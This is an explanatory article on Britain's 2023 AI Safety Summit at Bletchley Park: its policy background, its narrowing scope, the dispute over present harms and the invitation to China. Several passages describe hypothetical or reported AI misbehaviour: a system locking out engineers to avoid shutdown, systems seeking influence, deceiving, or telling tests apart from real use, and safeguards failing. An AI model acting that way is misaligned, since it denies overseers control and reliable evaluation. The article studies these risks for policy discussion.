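# Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park: aims, results and what lasted

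## British AI policy before the summit

The AI Safety Summit was an international meeting on the risks of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. About 150 government leaders and ministers, company executives, academics and civil society representatives attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). TechRepublic's *UK AI Safety Summit* lists Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, and Elon Musk among them. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration (the Declaration), a non-binding text on the dangers and benefits of such systems, according to the UK government's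 *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Britain also launched the AI Safety Institute (the Institute), a state body that tests AI models and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Britain commissioned an international scientific report under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Several governments and companies agreed that states should test new models before their release.

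### Britain's position in early 2023

Britain had left the European Union in 2020, and ministers saw the freedom to write their own AI rules as a benefit. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote the foreword to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), the white paper that set out how Britain meant to regulate AI. She wrote that Britain, outside the EU, could choose an approach that would make it an "AI superpower". Britain already ranked third in the world for AI research and development and had twice as many AI companies as any other European country. The government had invested more than £2.5 billion in AI since 2014, and British universities trained researchers who were in demand across the industry. The country's showpiece was DeepMind, the London laboratory whose software can predict the structure of almost every known protein.

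DeepMind, however, had belonged to Google since 2014. The white paper carefully and accurately calls it "a UK-based business". The companies building the largest models were nearly all American. Seven developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) published safety policies just before the summit, and all of them were American or had an American owner. By the count in UKTN's *AI Safety Summit takeaways* (2023), half of the industry delegates at Bletchley came from the United States, more than double the British number. A British government that wanted to look inside the most powerful models would therefore have to ask foreign firms for access, with little to bargain with except its market, its experts and its goodwill.

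Britain also had very little computing power of its own. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, a resource known as compute. The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, published in March 2023 by a panel under the Cambridge professor and Google research executive Zoubin Ghahramani, found that in November 2022 Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's capacity and none of the 25 most powerful machines. Its researchers could use fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the kind that AI laboratories then prized, while Leonardo, a single European public machine, had 14,000. OpenAI had used 10,000 chips in 2020 and Meta 21,400 in 2022. When scientists from Imperial College London and DeepMind devised a new way of solving the equations of quantum chemistry, they ran the calculations on a German supercomputer because no public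 machine in Britain could have handled them.

The panel concluded that "the UK lacks the agency to steer the development of frontier AI" because it had too little computing power. It asked for at least 3,000 top-grade chips immediately and for an exascale computer, one that performs a billion billion calculations a second, by 2026. Donelan's foreword lists £900 million towards both. Three thousand chips would have let British academics train a more ambitious large language model than BLOOM, which French researchers had built on a public machine, but that was under a third of the number OpenAI had used three years earlier. Britain has since built two flagship public supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Dawn, and the UK government's *Compute evidence annex* estimates that public-sector demand could reach 20 times their combined capacity by 2030.

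### The white paper of March 2023

A white paper states the policy a British government intends to follow, often with questions for the public. Donelan presented this one to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It sets out five principles. An AI system should be safe, secure and reliable. Its makers and users should be open about it and able to explain its decisions, to a degree that suits the risk. The system should treat people fairly. Someone should be clearly accountable for what it does. People should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

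The UK government gave existing regulators the job of applying these principles. The medicines regulator would work out what they meant for AI in medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority would do the same for credit scoring. The government planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law, an approach known as non-statutory regulation. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard" to the principles once Parliament had time, but they kept the option of dropping the idea if the scheme worked well enough without it.

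Ministers chose this approach because they thought the danger of AI depends mostly on what people do with it. A chatbot that handles returns for an online clothing shop needs less supervision than one used in medical diagnosis, so a single rule for chatbots would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Ministers also did not want to label whole sectors as dangerous, since software that spots surface scratches on machinery is fairly harmless even in a power station. They added that regulators should consider what would be lost by not using AI, and that a law written in a hurry would burden small firms and soon go out of date. For the same reason, they avoided a rigid legal definition of AI and described it as adaptive (it learns patterns that its makers may not foresee) and autonomous (it can act without a person directing each step).

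Most of this makes sense for a credit-scoring tool, but it works much less well for a large language model. Such models, including those behind ChatGPT, learn from huge quantities of text and can write, translate, program or advise. Regulators oversee particular uses, and one model can have thousands. Ministers acknowledged that these models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly spread to every product built on it. Yet they judged it "premature" to take specific regulatory action. They planned to monitor the models and asked the public whether measuring the computing power used in training could help, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

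One small team did focus on these models: the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had announced that same month, with £100 million to follow. Its first purpose was to help Britain build and adopt the technology. Ministers didn't rename it the Frontier AI Taskforce, to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk, until 7 September, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

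More than 400 people and organisations answered the consultation. Lawyers mainly noticed how far Britain's approach differed from the EU's. Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* pointed out that Britain, unlike the EU, planned neither a new law nor a new regulator. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, described the government as "swimming against the tide" at a time when even AI developers were calling for robust rules. The criticism has some force for general-purpose models, for which the white paper offered little beyond monitoring, but less for ordinary uses, many of which were already covered by equality, data protection and product safety law. The argument over whether Britain should legislate continued long after the white paper, and after the government that wrote it had left office.

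### The vocabulary of the summit

The terms officials chose in autumn 2023 are still in use, and several have narrower meanings than they seem to.

*Frontier AI* is the broadest term. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) applies it to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, and to some narrow systems that could do serious harm. In October 2023 the general-purpose models were chiefly those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, which the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, gives as examples. The definition sets no model size or test score. It depends on the most advanced models of the day, so a model can be frontier AI one year and fall well behind the next.

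The summit focused on two dangers from such systems. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as someone with no training in biology getting a chatbot to coach them through growing a dangerous virus. This worry has since become more concrete. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making biological weapons.

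*Loss of control* is a situation in which an AI system acts against human intent and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a program told to keep a company's servers running might lock out the engineers who try to switch it off. Experts were divided over the idea in 2023, and the government's discussion paper called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". *UK government publishes Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, highlighted that passage the week before the summit.

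Finding out whether a model poses either danger requires an *evaluation*, a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In one type, the uplift study, two groups of people attempt the same task, one using the model and the other only the internet, and researchers compare the results. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so evaluations could miss a dangerous ability.

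*Pre-release testing* is evaluation of a model by someone outside the company before the model becomes available. For example, a government team might spend some weeks testing whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks. A developer's own checks, even thorough ones, do not count because the developer also decides what to look for and what to publish.

In 2023 no British law obliged developers to hand over models for testing, so the summit had to rely on *voluntary commitments*, which are public promises by companies or governments that no law enforces. A developer that agrees to let the Institute test its next model and then changes its mind may be embarrassed, but it pays no fine. Much the same is true of a *company safety policy*, a developer's published account of how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when it finds them. A typical policy might promise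 extra security around any model that can help with a biological weapon. The seven sets of policies from October 2023 were early examples. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025.

### Other international work on AI

Several international efforts to govern AI were under way before the summit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, had agreed principles for AI in 2019, and the white paper's five principles build on them. Britain had helped to found the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of 29 countries that began in 2020. The recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, covered more countries than any other text, and the UN was setting up an expert advisory body. At the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation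 separate from the EU, governments were negotiating the first treaty on AI, and a British official sat on the negotiating committee's bureau.

Two efforts were closer to what Britain planned. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, a binding law that sets duties for uses of AI according to their risk. The G7 group of large democracies, under Japan's presidency, had begun the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI.

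The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, set five objectives and limited the meeting mainly to two risks from frontier AI, misuse and loss of control. Officials wrote that misinformation, bias and job losses from automation also mattered, but that existing international processes and national policy could best deal with them.

On rules for companies, Britain was partly repeating what the G7 had just done. The G7's Hiroshima code addressed many of the same companies, and summit participants expected it to become a baseline for frontier developers, according to the UK government's own summary. But the code did not give any government a team that could test a model, and it did not provide a shared scientific account of the risks. China was also not a member of the G7, the OECD, the Global Partnership or the Council of Europe. It was a member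 of the UN and UNESCO, but their agenda was far wider.

In March, British ministers had decided to wait before acting on the same models that they now wanted other countries to discuss. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, called the white paper "well received" and welcomed the summit as a space for discussion. But it wrote that Britain was arguably trying to "run before it can walk", and asked whether a country could lead the world towards a position that it had not yet worked out for itself.

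## Choosing the most advanced systems as the subject, May to October 2023

### The Downing Street meeting and the Washington announcement

On 24 May 2023, eight weeks after the white paper was published, the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) in Downing Street. Chloe Smith, standing in for Donelan as technology secretary, joined them. According to their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" (threats to humanity's survival). The three executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce. Sunak told them that AI safety would increasingly need international work and that Britain was well placed to lead it, but the statement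 does not mention a summit.

Sunak described the meeting again three years later, in an interview for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He remembered the executives telling him that AI was improving faster and faster and would greatly affect national security, employment and the work of government. He said even they had not expected such speed. Sunak's memory of the day his best-known project began deserves some caution, but the 2023 statement supports most of it. The main difference is that the statement mentions existential threats, while his recollection, as the newspaper reports it, does not.

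Less than a week after the meeting, hundreds of scientists and technology executives, including all three of Sunak's visitors, signed a one-sentence warning that grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers then as "in a state of panic".

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, while visiting President Joe Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cites the experts' warning from the week before as a reason to act. Sunak also wanted a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023).

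In June, officials wrote that the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems", so the most advanced models were still one topic among several.

### How the subject narrowed

On 10 August Sunak appointed Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black to prepare the summit. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people found technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder of high-risk science. Black had been deputy national security adviser and Britain's "sherpa", or chief negotiator, for the G7 and G20. The UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations* notes that people from the private sector rarely get diplomatic jobs of this kind. By then officials had changed their wording, writing that the summit would look at AI risks "especially at the frontier of development" and calling it the first global AI safety summit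 to focus on frontier systems.

On 4 September, as Donelan opened formal talks with other countries and some of the companies, the UK government published five objectives:

1. Agree on what risks frontier AI poses and why they call for action.
2. Set up a continuing process for countries to work together on frontier AI safety, in support of national and international rules.
3. Work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer.
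4. Find subjects for joint safety research, such as how to evaluate models and what new standards governments need.
5. Show how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

Four of the summit's five objectives concern safety, and the first three are specifically about frontier AI. Officials' example of a risk was the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity.

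In the scope paper, which followed on 25 September, officials defined AI safety very broadly, as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological or economic. They limited the summit to misuse and loss of control. Other harms, including bias, also fell under the definition, but officials left them to other forums and national policy. The UK government wrote that the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative".

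Clifford explained the reasoning to MPs a week after the summit, calling autumn 2023 "the calm before the storm" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. Spending more had so far produced more capable models, but even their makers could not predict what a particular model would be able to do, and almost anyone would be able to use it.

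That argument is fairly modest. It assumes only that the next models might help malicious people and that governments had perhaps a year to prepare, not that machines will outwit humanity. Because it is about timing, it better explains why ministers wanted a summit quickly than why the summit should leave out other subjects.

### The discussion paper and Sunak's speech

The government published its discussion paper on the risks in the last week of October. The chair's summary of the summit dates it to 25 October, but the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* announced it as new on 26 October. Officials based the paper partly on intelligence assessments and stressed that it was not government policy.

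The paper groups the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, so it covers more than the summit's stated subject. The section on societal harms deals with false information, lost jobs and bias. It explains, for instance, that deleting race and sex from training data rarely removes a model's bias, because the model can infer both from names and other details.

The UK government was cautious in its claims about how the models of 2023 could be misused. It said they gave attackers limited help with hacking because they often made things up, though they saved skilled criminals time. In biology, they could explain laboratory methods and troubleshoot experiments. But no study had properly compared them with an ordinary web search, so nobody yet knew whether they added anything to one. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without supervision, tended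 to get stuck in loops.

Officials described two ways of losing control. In one, people gradually hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better at the job, until taking them back becomes too costly or risky. In the other, a system acts to increase its own influence. It would need a disposition to do so, either because someone had instructed it or because training had left it with the wrong goal, and enough ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. The models of 2023 could keep up a lie in simple games of deception, but none could copy itself, survive and adapt on the internet. Some researchers thought AI development would lead to the second kind of loss of control by default. Others doubted that anyone could judge such scenarios at all.

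The paper also contains an economic argument for government involvement. A company that releases a dangerous model bears only part of any resulting harm, as a polluter does, and one that spends an extra six months on safety may lose its market to a rival. Developers might therefore test too little even if they wanted to do more.

Sunak used this material to make a public case on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. He said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and that criminals could use it for cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the most unlikely and extreme cases, he said, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this risk, which some experts thought would never materialise. But he argued that leaders had a duty to act because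 the consequences would be very serious if it did, and many of the biggest developers were themselves warning about it.

Sunak also argued that governments should test the models. Only the companies were doing so, he said, and they were competing to build the best ones fastest, while only governments could properly assess threats to national security. He used this argument to justify a new state testing institute. In the same speech, he confirmed the invitation to China and said that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

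The second argument is stronger because it holds even if loss of control never happens. The first is a reason to study an unlikely catastrophe, but it can't show how much of a two-day summit to spend on it. To justify that share of the time, the government also needed its claim that other bodies were already dealing with the other harms.

### Stated aims and inferred motives

Sunak said he wanted Britain to lead because it was morally right, given the country's historic role in the world, and because a leader in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. Commentators suspected further motives, some better supported by evidence than others.

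The best documented motive is Britain's search for a role after Brexit. Officials wrote in June that leaving the EU let Britain act faster. Sunak said he wanted the country to be "not just the intellectual home, but the geographical home" of AI safety, in the wording reported by Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023). In Washington he was asked why a country as big as the United States would listen to a "mid-sized" one, according to Verdict's *UK to host world summit on AI*. Observers quoted by ITPro Today saw an attempt to recover lost influence.

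The government's closeness to the American companies is also partly documented. The June announcement included endorsements from Hassabis, Amodei and a Microsoft vice-president, and news that Palantir, an American data company, would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices the month before. The government clearly wanted these firms' investment as well as access to their models, but this does not show that the firms chose the subject.

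Sunak had to call an election by January 2025. He ended the speech by asking the public to trust him to make "the right long-term decisions". A photograph published with Gill's comment, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, shows him in front of the Conservative slogan "Long-term decisions for a brighter future". The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* suggested that he also had his legacy and his own future in mind. Sunak used the summit politically, but that doesn't prove he held it for that reason.

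### The dispute over present and future harms

Four days after the scope paper came out, McBride (2023), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, criticised the summit in *Why the UK AI Safety Summit will fail to be meaningful*. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that, after Sunak's speech, experts complained he was still concentrating on speculative catastrophes and neglecting harm that AI was already doing.

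The most organised protest came on 30 October, two days before the summit, when more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. Three groups coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose 48 unions have 5.5 million members; and the Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute among the signatories. The American union federation AFL-CIO and the European and international trade union confederations also signed.

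The signatories objected to the guest list, calling the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the workers and communities AI affected most. They also objected to the subject, saying the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems built by the companies that now wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of harm were an employee fired by an algorithm, a borrower unfairly profiled because of a postcode, and people living under biometric surveillance or discredited predictive policing. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already exposing citizens to error and bias through automated decisions.

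The critics disagreed with the government mostly about priorities and who would take part in setting them. Few dismissed the future risks. Mary Towers of the TUC, interviewed for the Royal Academy of Engineering's *AI blog series Mary Towers*, agreed that the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, deserved attention as long as they did not crowd out immediate ones. The letter's signatories argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

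Clifford defended the government's guest list by saying that the venue had room for only about 100 people, according to Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit*. Officials held events beforehand with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, took questions online, and said they had heard from hundreds of people and organisations. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technology, told MPs that civil society groups did attend, and that the published list of them did not fit the idea that ministers had invited only those worried about extinction. This is a fair reply to the charge that nobody listened, but a weaker one to the TUC, which had asked for proper representation at the summit itself. The choice of subject also favoured big companies, because only a handful of firms, nearly all of them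 American or Chinese, build frontier models.

The main reply to criticism of the summit's narrow scope was that it avoided duplicating other work. This argument had some merit internationally, because the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU's AI Act were already under negotiation, and nobody else had brought the United States and China together to discuss the most dangerous capabilities. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, credited the government with defining the scope precisely and judged the summit a substantive contribution.

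The argument was weaker at home, because the white paper, the British process that was supposed to deal with bias and job losses, gave regulators no new powers. Biden had signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy use of AI in the week of the summit, and Mian told MPs that the summit and the white paper together covered much of the same ground as the order. Greg Clark, who chaired the MPs' committee, later pointed out that American officials were already drafting detailed requirements for government uses of AI such as facial matching, tenant screening and asylum decisions, and suggested that Britain was behind. Mian disagreed. Clark told him that the work on frontier models was valuable but that "it is important to do both at the same time".

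Clifford also argued that the summit had not really excluded present harms. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, since 12 months was a long time in AI. Government researchers had opened a round table on AI's effects on society with a demonstration of bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when a user's messages hinted at a working-class background. The example was slightly awkward for the government, whose scope paper had left bias to other forums. The paper's wording on scope did not change after the letter, and the version updated on 31 October matches an earlier PDF, *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, on this point. The agenda was broader in practice than the official scope, but critics who had read only the scope paper had good reason to object.

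Participants at Bletchley also held "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", according to the UK government's record in the chair's summary. They agreed that misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability were particularly pressing. But some suggested that wider social effects might also be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and participants on both days asked for action on current harms to be as energetic as action on frontier ones. Kamala Harris also urged attention to near-term risks in a London speech on the summit's first day, which Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) highlighted. Clifford later said that whether bias and unequal economic effects count as safety issues was one of the hardest questions to agree on.

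The letter's signatories also objected that the companies were steering the agenda towards distant dangers and away from their present conduct. Clifford denied that this was regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. He said that anyone building something unusually powerful should face unusual scrutiny, and that the government was asking a few very large corporations, not small businesses, to open their models to testing. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that safety rules would crush small competitors, but it is less reassuring about the large companies, since they had helped to persuade Sunak of the danger and the scrutiny was voluntary.

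Other critics blamed the funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time, and part of which treats preventing AI catastrophe as a high priority. Spiked's hostile opinion column *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) argued that money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried had made fringe ideas respectable, and that their followers had "captured Westminster". *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of algorithms, is more measured. It accepts that long-term risks are serious but argues that effective altruism and longtermism, a related school concerned with the far future, receive outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions.

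Such funding helps to explain why the worry about catastrophe had so many trained advocates by 2023, but it isn't evidence that the funders picked the summit's subject. A simpler explanation is the sequence of events from May to June, when three chief executives warned the prime minister and hundreds of experts then issued a public warning. Officials also consulted experts who disagreed about the danger. The eight outside experts who commented on the UK government's discussion paper included Bengio and Paul Christiano, both worried about losing control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known sceptic about such forecasts.

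Several observers accepted some of the criticism but still defended the attempt. Gill, writing for the Institute for Government the week before the summit, acknowledged complaints about a narrow guest list and a doom-laden focus but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the summit a "jamboree" in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* and found its agreements thin on detail. He still concluded that it had moved the world forward on AI safety.

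As of 2026, the choice to focus on misuse looks much better than its critics expected. The agents of 2023 got stuck in loops. Their successors can complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human hacker usually needs, according to Institute tests reported by The New York Times in May 2026. In April, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the harm it might do to the world's computer networks. The evidence on biology is less direct. The Institute's testers got a chatbot to produce a step-by-step recipe for anthrax, which shows that its safeguards failed but not that a novice could follow the recipe in a laboratory. The Institute has also found that chatbots can change people's political opinions, a danger that the scope paper would probably have left to others.

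## The decision to invite China, August to November 2023

Once ministers had made the most advanced models the subject of the summit, they had to decide whether to invite China. In 2023 the brokerage CLSA counted at least 130 large language models in China, 40 per cent of the world's total, compared with 50 per cent in the United States, according to *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. These figures don't measure the models' quality. Jeffrey Ding, an expert on Chinese technology, told Henshall (2023) in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that ChatGPT sometimes beat ErnieBot, the chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, even in Chinese. Ding still ranked China with the United States as one of the two major developers of frontier models.

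### The invitation and the row at home

The government had first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries", a phrase the Financial Times recalled when ministers changed course. In August the government had still not decided whether to invite China. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) listed China's participation and the summit's date among the matters yet to be settled. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on reducing risks from AI, told The National (2023) that Britain and its allies should join forces with China on AI instead of competing with it.

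James Cleverly went to Beijing on 30 August, the first visit by a British foreign secretary in five years, and said there that isolating China would be a mistake. Sunak met the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, at the G20 summit in New Delhi on 10 September. Just before the meeting, news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher earlier in the year on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied it. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to classify China formally as a threat, but Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge", HuffPost UK reported.

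Beijing was unhappy too. *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in China Daily, another state newspaper, blamed "anti-China forces" in London for spoiling the thaw in relations. British officials were by then saying China would take part "in some capacity", which China Daily took to mean on the sidelines. The editorial called it "ludicrous" to expect a Chinese delegation to wait around while like-minded countries made the decisions.

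Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September. He said Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI if it excluded one of the leading countries in the field, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. Downing Street would not tell The Independent whether Sunak had invited President Xi Jinping. Hughes (2023), in *China invited to Rishi Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*, reported that officials were still working out with Beijing how China would take part. At the United Nations that week, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Financial Times, "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China."

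China accepted, but its attendance remained in doubt until the last few days. On 17 October the United States tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. The next day Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative. *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), published by the London foreign affairs think tank Chatham House, summarised the initiative as calling for countries to work together and opposing "barriers and unilateral coercive measures". Chatham House thought China was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute.

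The row peaked on 26 October, when Dowden told BBC radio that China had accepted the invitation and that he expected it to come, but that ministers would "wait and see who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*. In his Royal Society speech the same day, Sunak said that a serious strategy for AI meant "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers", and that inviting China might not have been easy but was right.

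In a letter that became public after the speech, Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and that no reasonable person could expect China to keep to anything agreed at such a summit. She also reminded him that Dowden himself, as digital secretary in 2020, had ordered equipment from the Chinese company Huawei removed from Britain's 5G networks, as City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reported. Sunak did not withdraw the invitation, but he admitted that day that he could not say with "100% certainty" that Chinese officials would come, according to The Independent's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023). Four days later Reuters reported that China was sending a vice-minister, and Chinese state television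 confirmed it.

### Who came from China and what they said

The vice-minister was Wu Zhaohui, from the Ministry of Science and Technology. Foreign ministry officials came with him, as did representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and of Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies. The UK government's list of attending organisations also included Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group. According to *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a client note by the consultancy Edelman Global Advisory, the academics included Yi Zeng, who had told the UN Security Council that AI might one day cause human extinction.

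Wu spoke at the opening session on 1 November, on the same stage as Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. He said China was willing to talk to all sides about AI safety and to help build an international system for governing it. He also insisted on human control of AI, which the broadcaster RTHK used as the headline of its report, *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023) reports that he presented Xi's new initiative to the other delegates and asked for developing countries to have more say. The state news agency Xinhua also stressed this demand in *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

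Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, read two of Wu's points as aimed at the US government. Wu said that all countries, whatever their size, "have equal rights to develop and use AI", in the official translation carried by Reuters. Drexel took this as a reference to the American chip controls. Wu also defended releasing AI models openly for anyone to download. China benefited from that practice, while some in the West were starting to worry that it would give criminals access to dangerous models.

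Some Chinese scientists went further than Wu. In October, Bengio had convened Chinese and Western researchers at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, together with Andrew Yao, one of China's most famous computer scientists, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. They jointly called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks from advanced AI, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from Russell's research centre, CHAI. Yao also co-wrote a paper that month calling for tighter regulation. Drexel found this surprising, because the Chinese authorities rarely welcome public demands, and suspected that officials had approved it in advance.

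Clifford had seen some of the same concern in Beijing, which he and other members of the summit team visited that autumn. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, an interview from March 2024, he said that persuading China to talk had been more like "pushing on an open door" than anyone had expected. Researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI gave the British visitors a presentation on AI systems that copy and improve themselves, and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Clifford thought the list could have come from a Western forum on AI risk. He was not a neutral judge of his own diplomacy, but Wu's speech and the Ditchley meeting support his claim that China was willing to talk.

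### The division between the two days

Britain dealt with the objections by holding, in effect, two meetings. On the first day, China joined all the other delegations and agreed the Declaration, which included some wording that suited China. On the second day, Sunak chaired a smaller group that the government again described as like-minded. The resulting statement on testing new models, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. It also names ten AI companies and business units, none of them Chinese.

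Clifford later said this had been the plan from the start. He described a global layer, which the team had always expected to be "thin", and a Western layer that was "quite thick and getting thicker". China was only in the global layer. Another 17 countries that agreed the Declaration, including India and Brazil, are also missing from the testing statement.

The division was less strict in practice than it looked. On 3 November the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended the leaders' meeting the day before, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (Hall and Ray, 2023) also describes him as present at the closed-door meetings, but it was written the following week and may rely on the ministry's account. Wu was not on Britain's list of participants and did not appear in the handshakes or the group photograph.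 Many observers assumed that China had left after the first day, and the Edelman note says that Britain excluded it from the second day's talks on national security. A photograph published by the British government shows that Donelan met Wu separately on 2 November.

Neither side explained the arrangement. A British spokesperson would not discuss individual countries, and the Chinese ministry told reporters to ask the British. It also declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. Dowden had told Bloomberg TV the day before that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. Reuters mentioned the possibility that a vice-minister was too junior to stand beside the American vice-president and the president of the European Commission.

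Whatever the reason, the arrangement let Sunak show Conservative MPs a photograph of allies. It also let Beijing say that its representative had attended, which answered the complaint in China Daily about waiting on the sidelines. But it meant that the companies most likely to catch up with the American developers took no part in the promise on testing.

### How the arguments held up

At the closing press conference on 2 November, Sunak said his critics had been wrong. "Some said, we shouldn't even invite China", he told reporters, while others had said that Britain would never get an agreement with it (Sunak 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). He had a good answer to the second group, since China had agreed the Declaration, but this did not address Truss's objection that China's signature would be worthless.

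Her prediction is hard to test because the Declaration gives governments no specific duties that China could be shown to have broken. For the same reason, China's signature is weak evidence that she was wrong.

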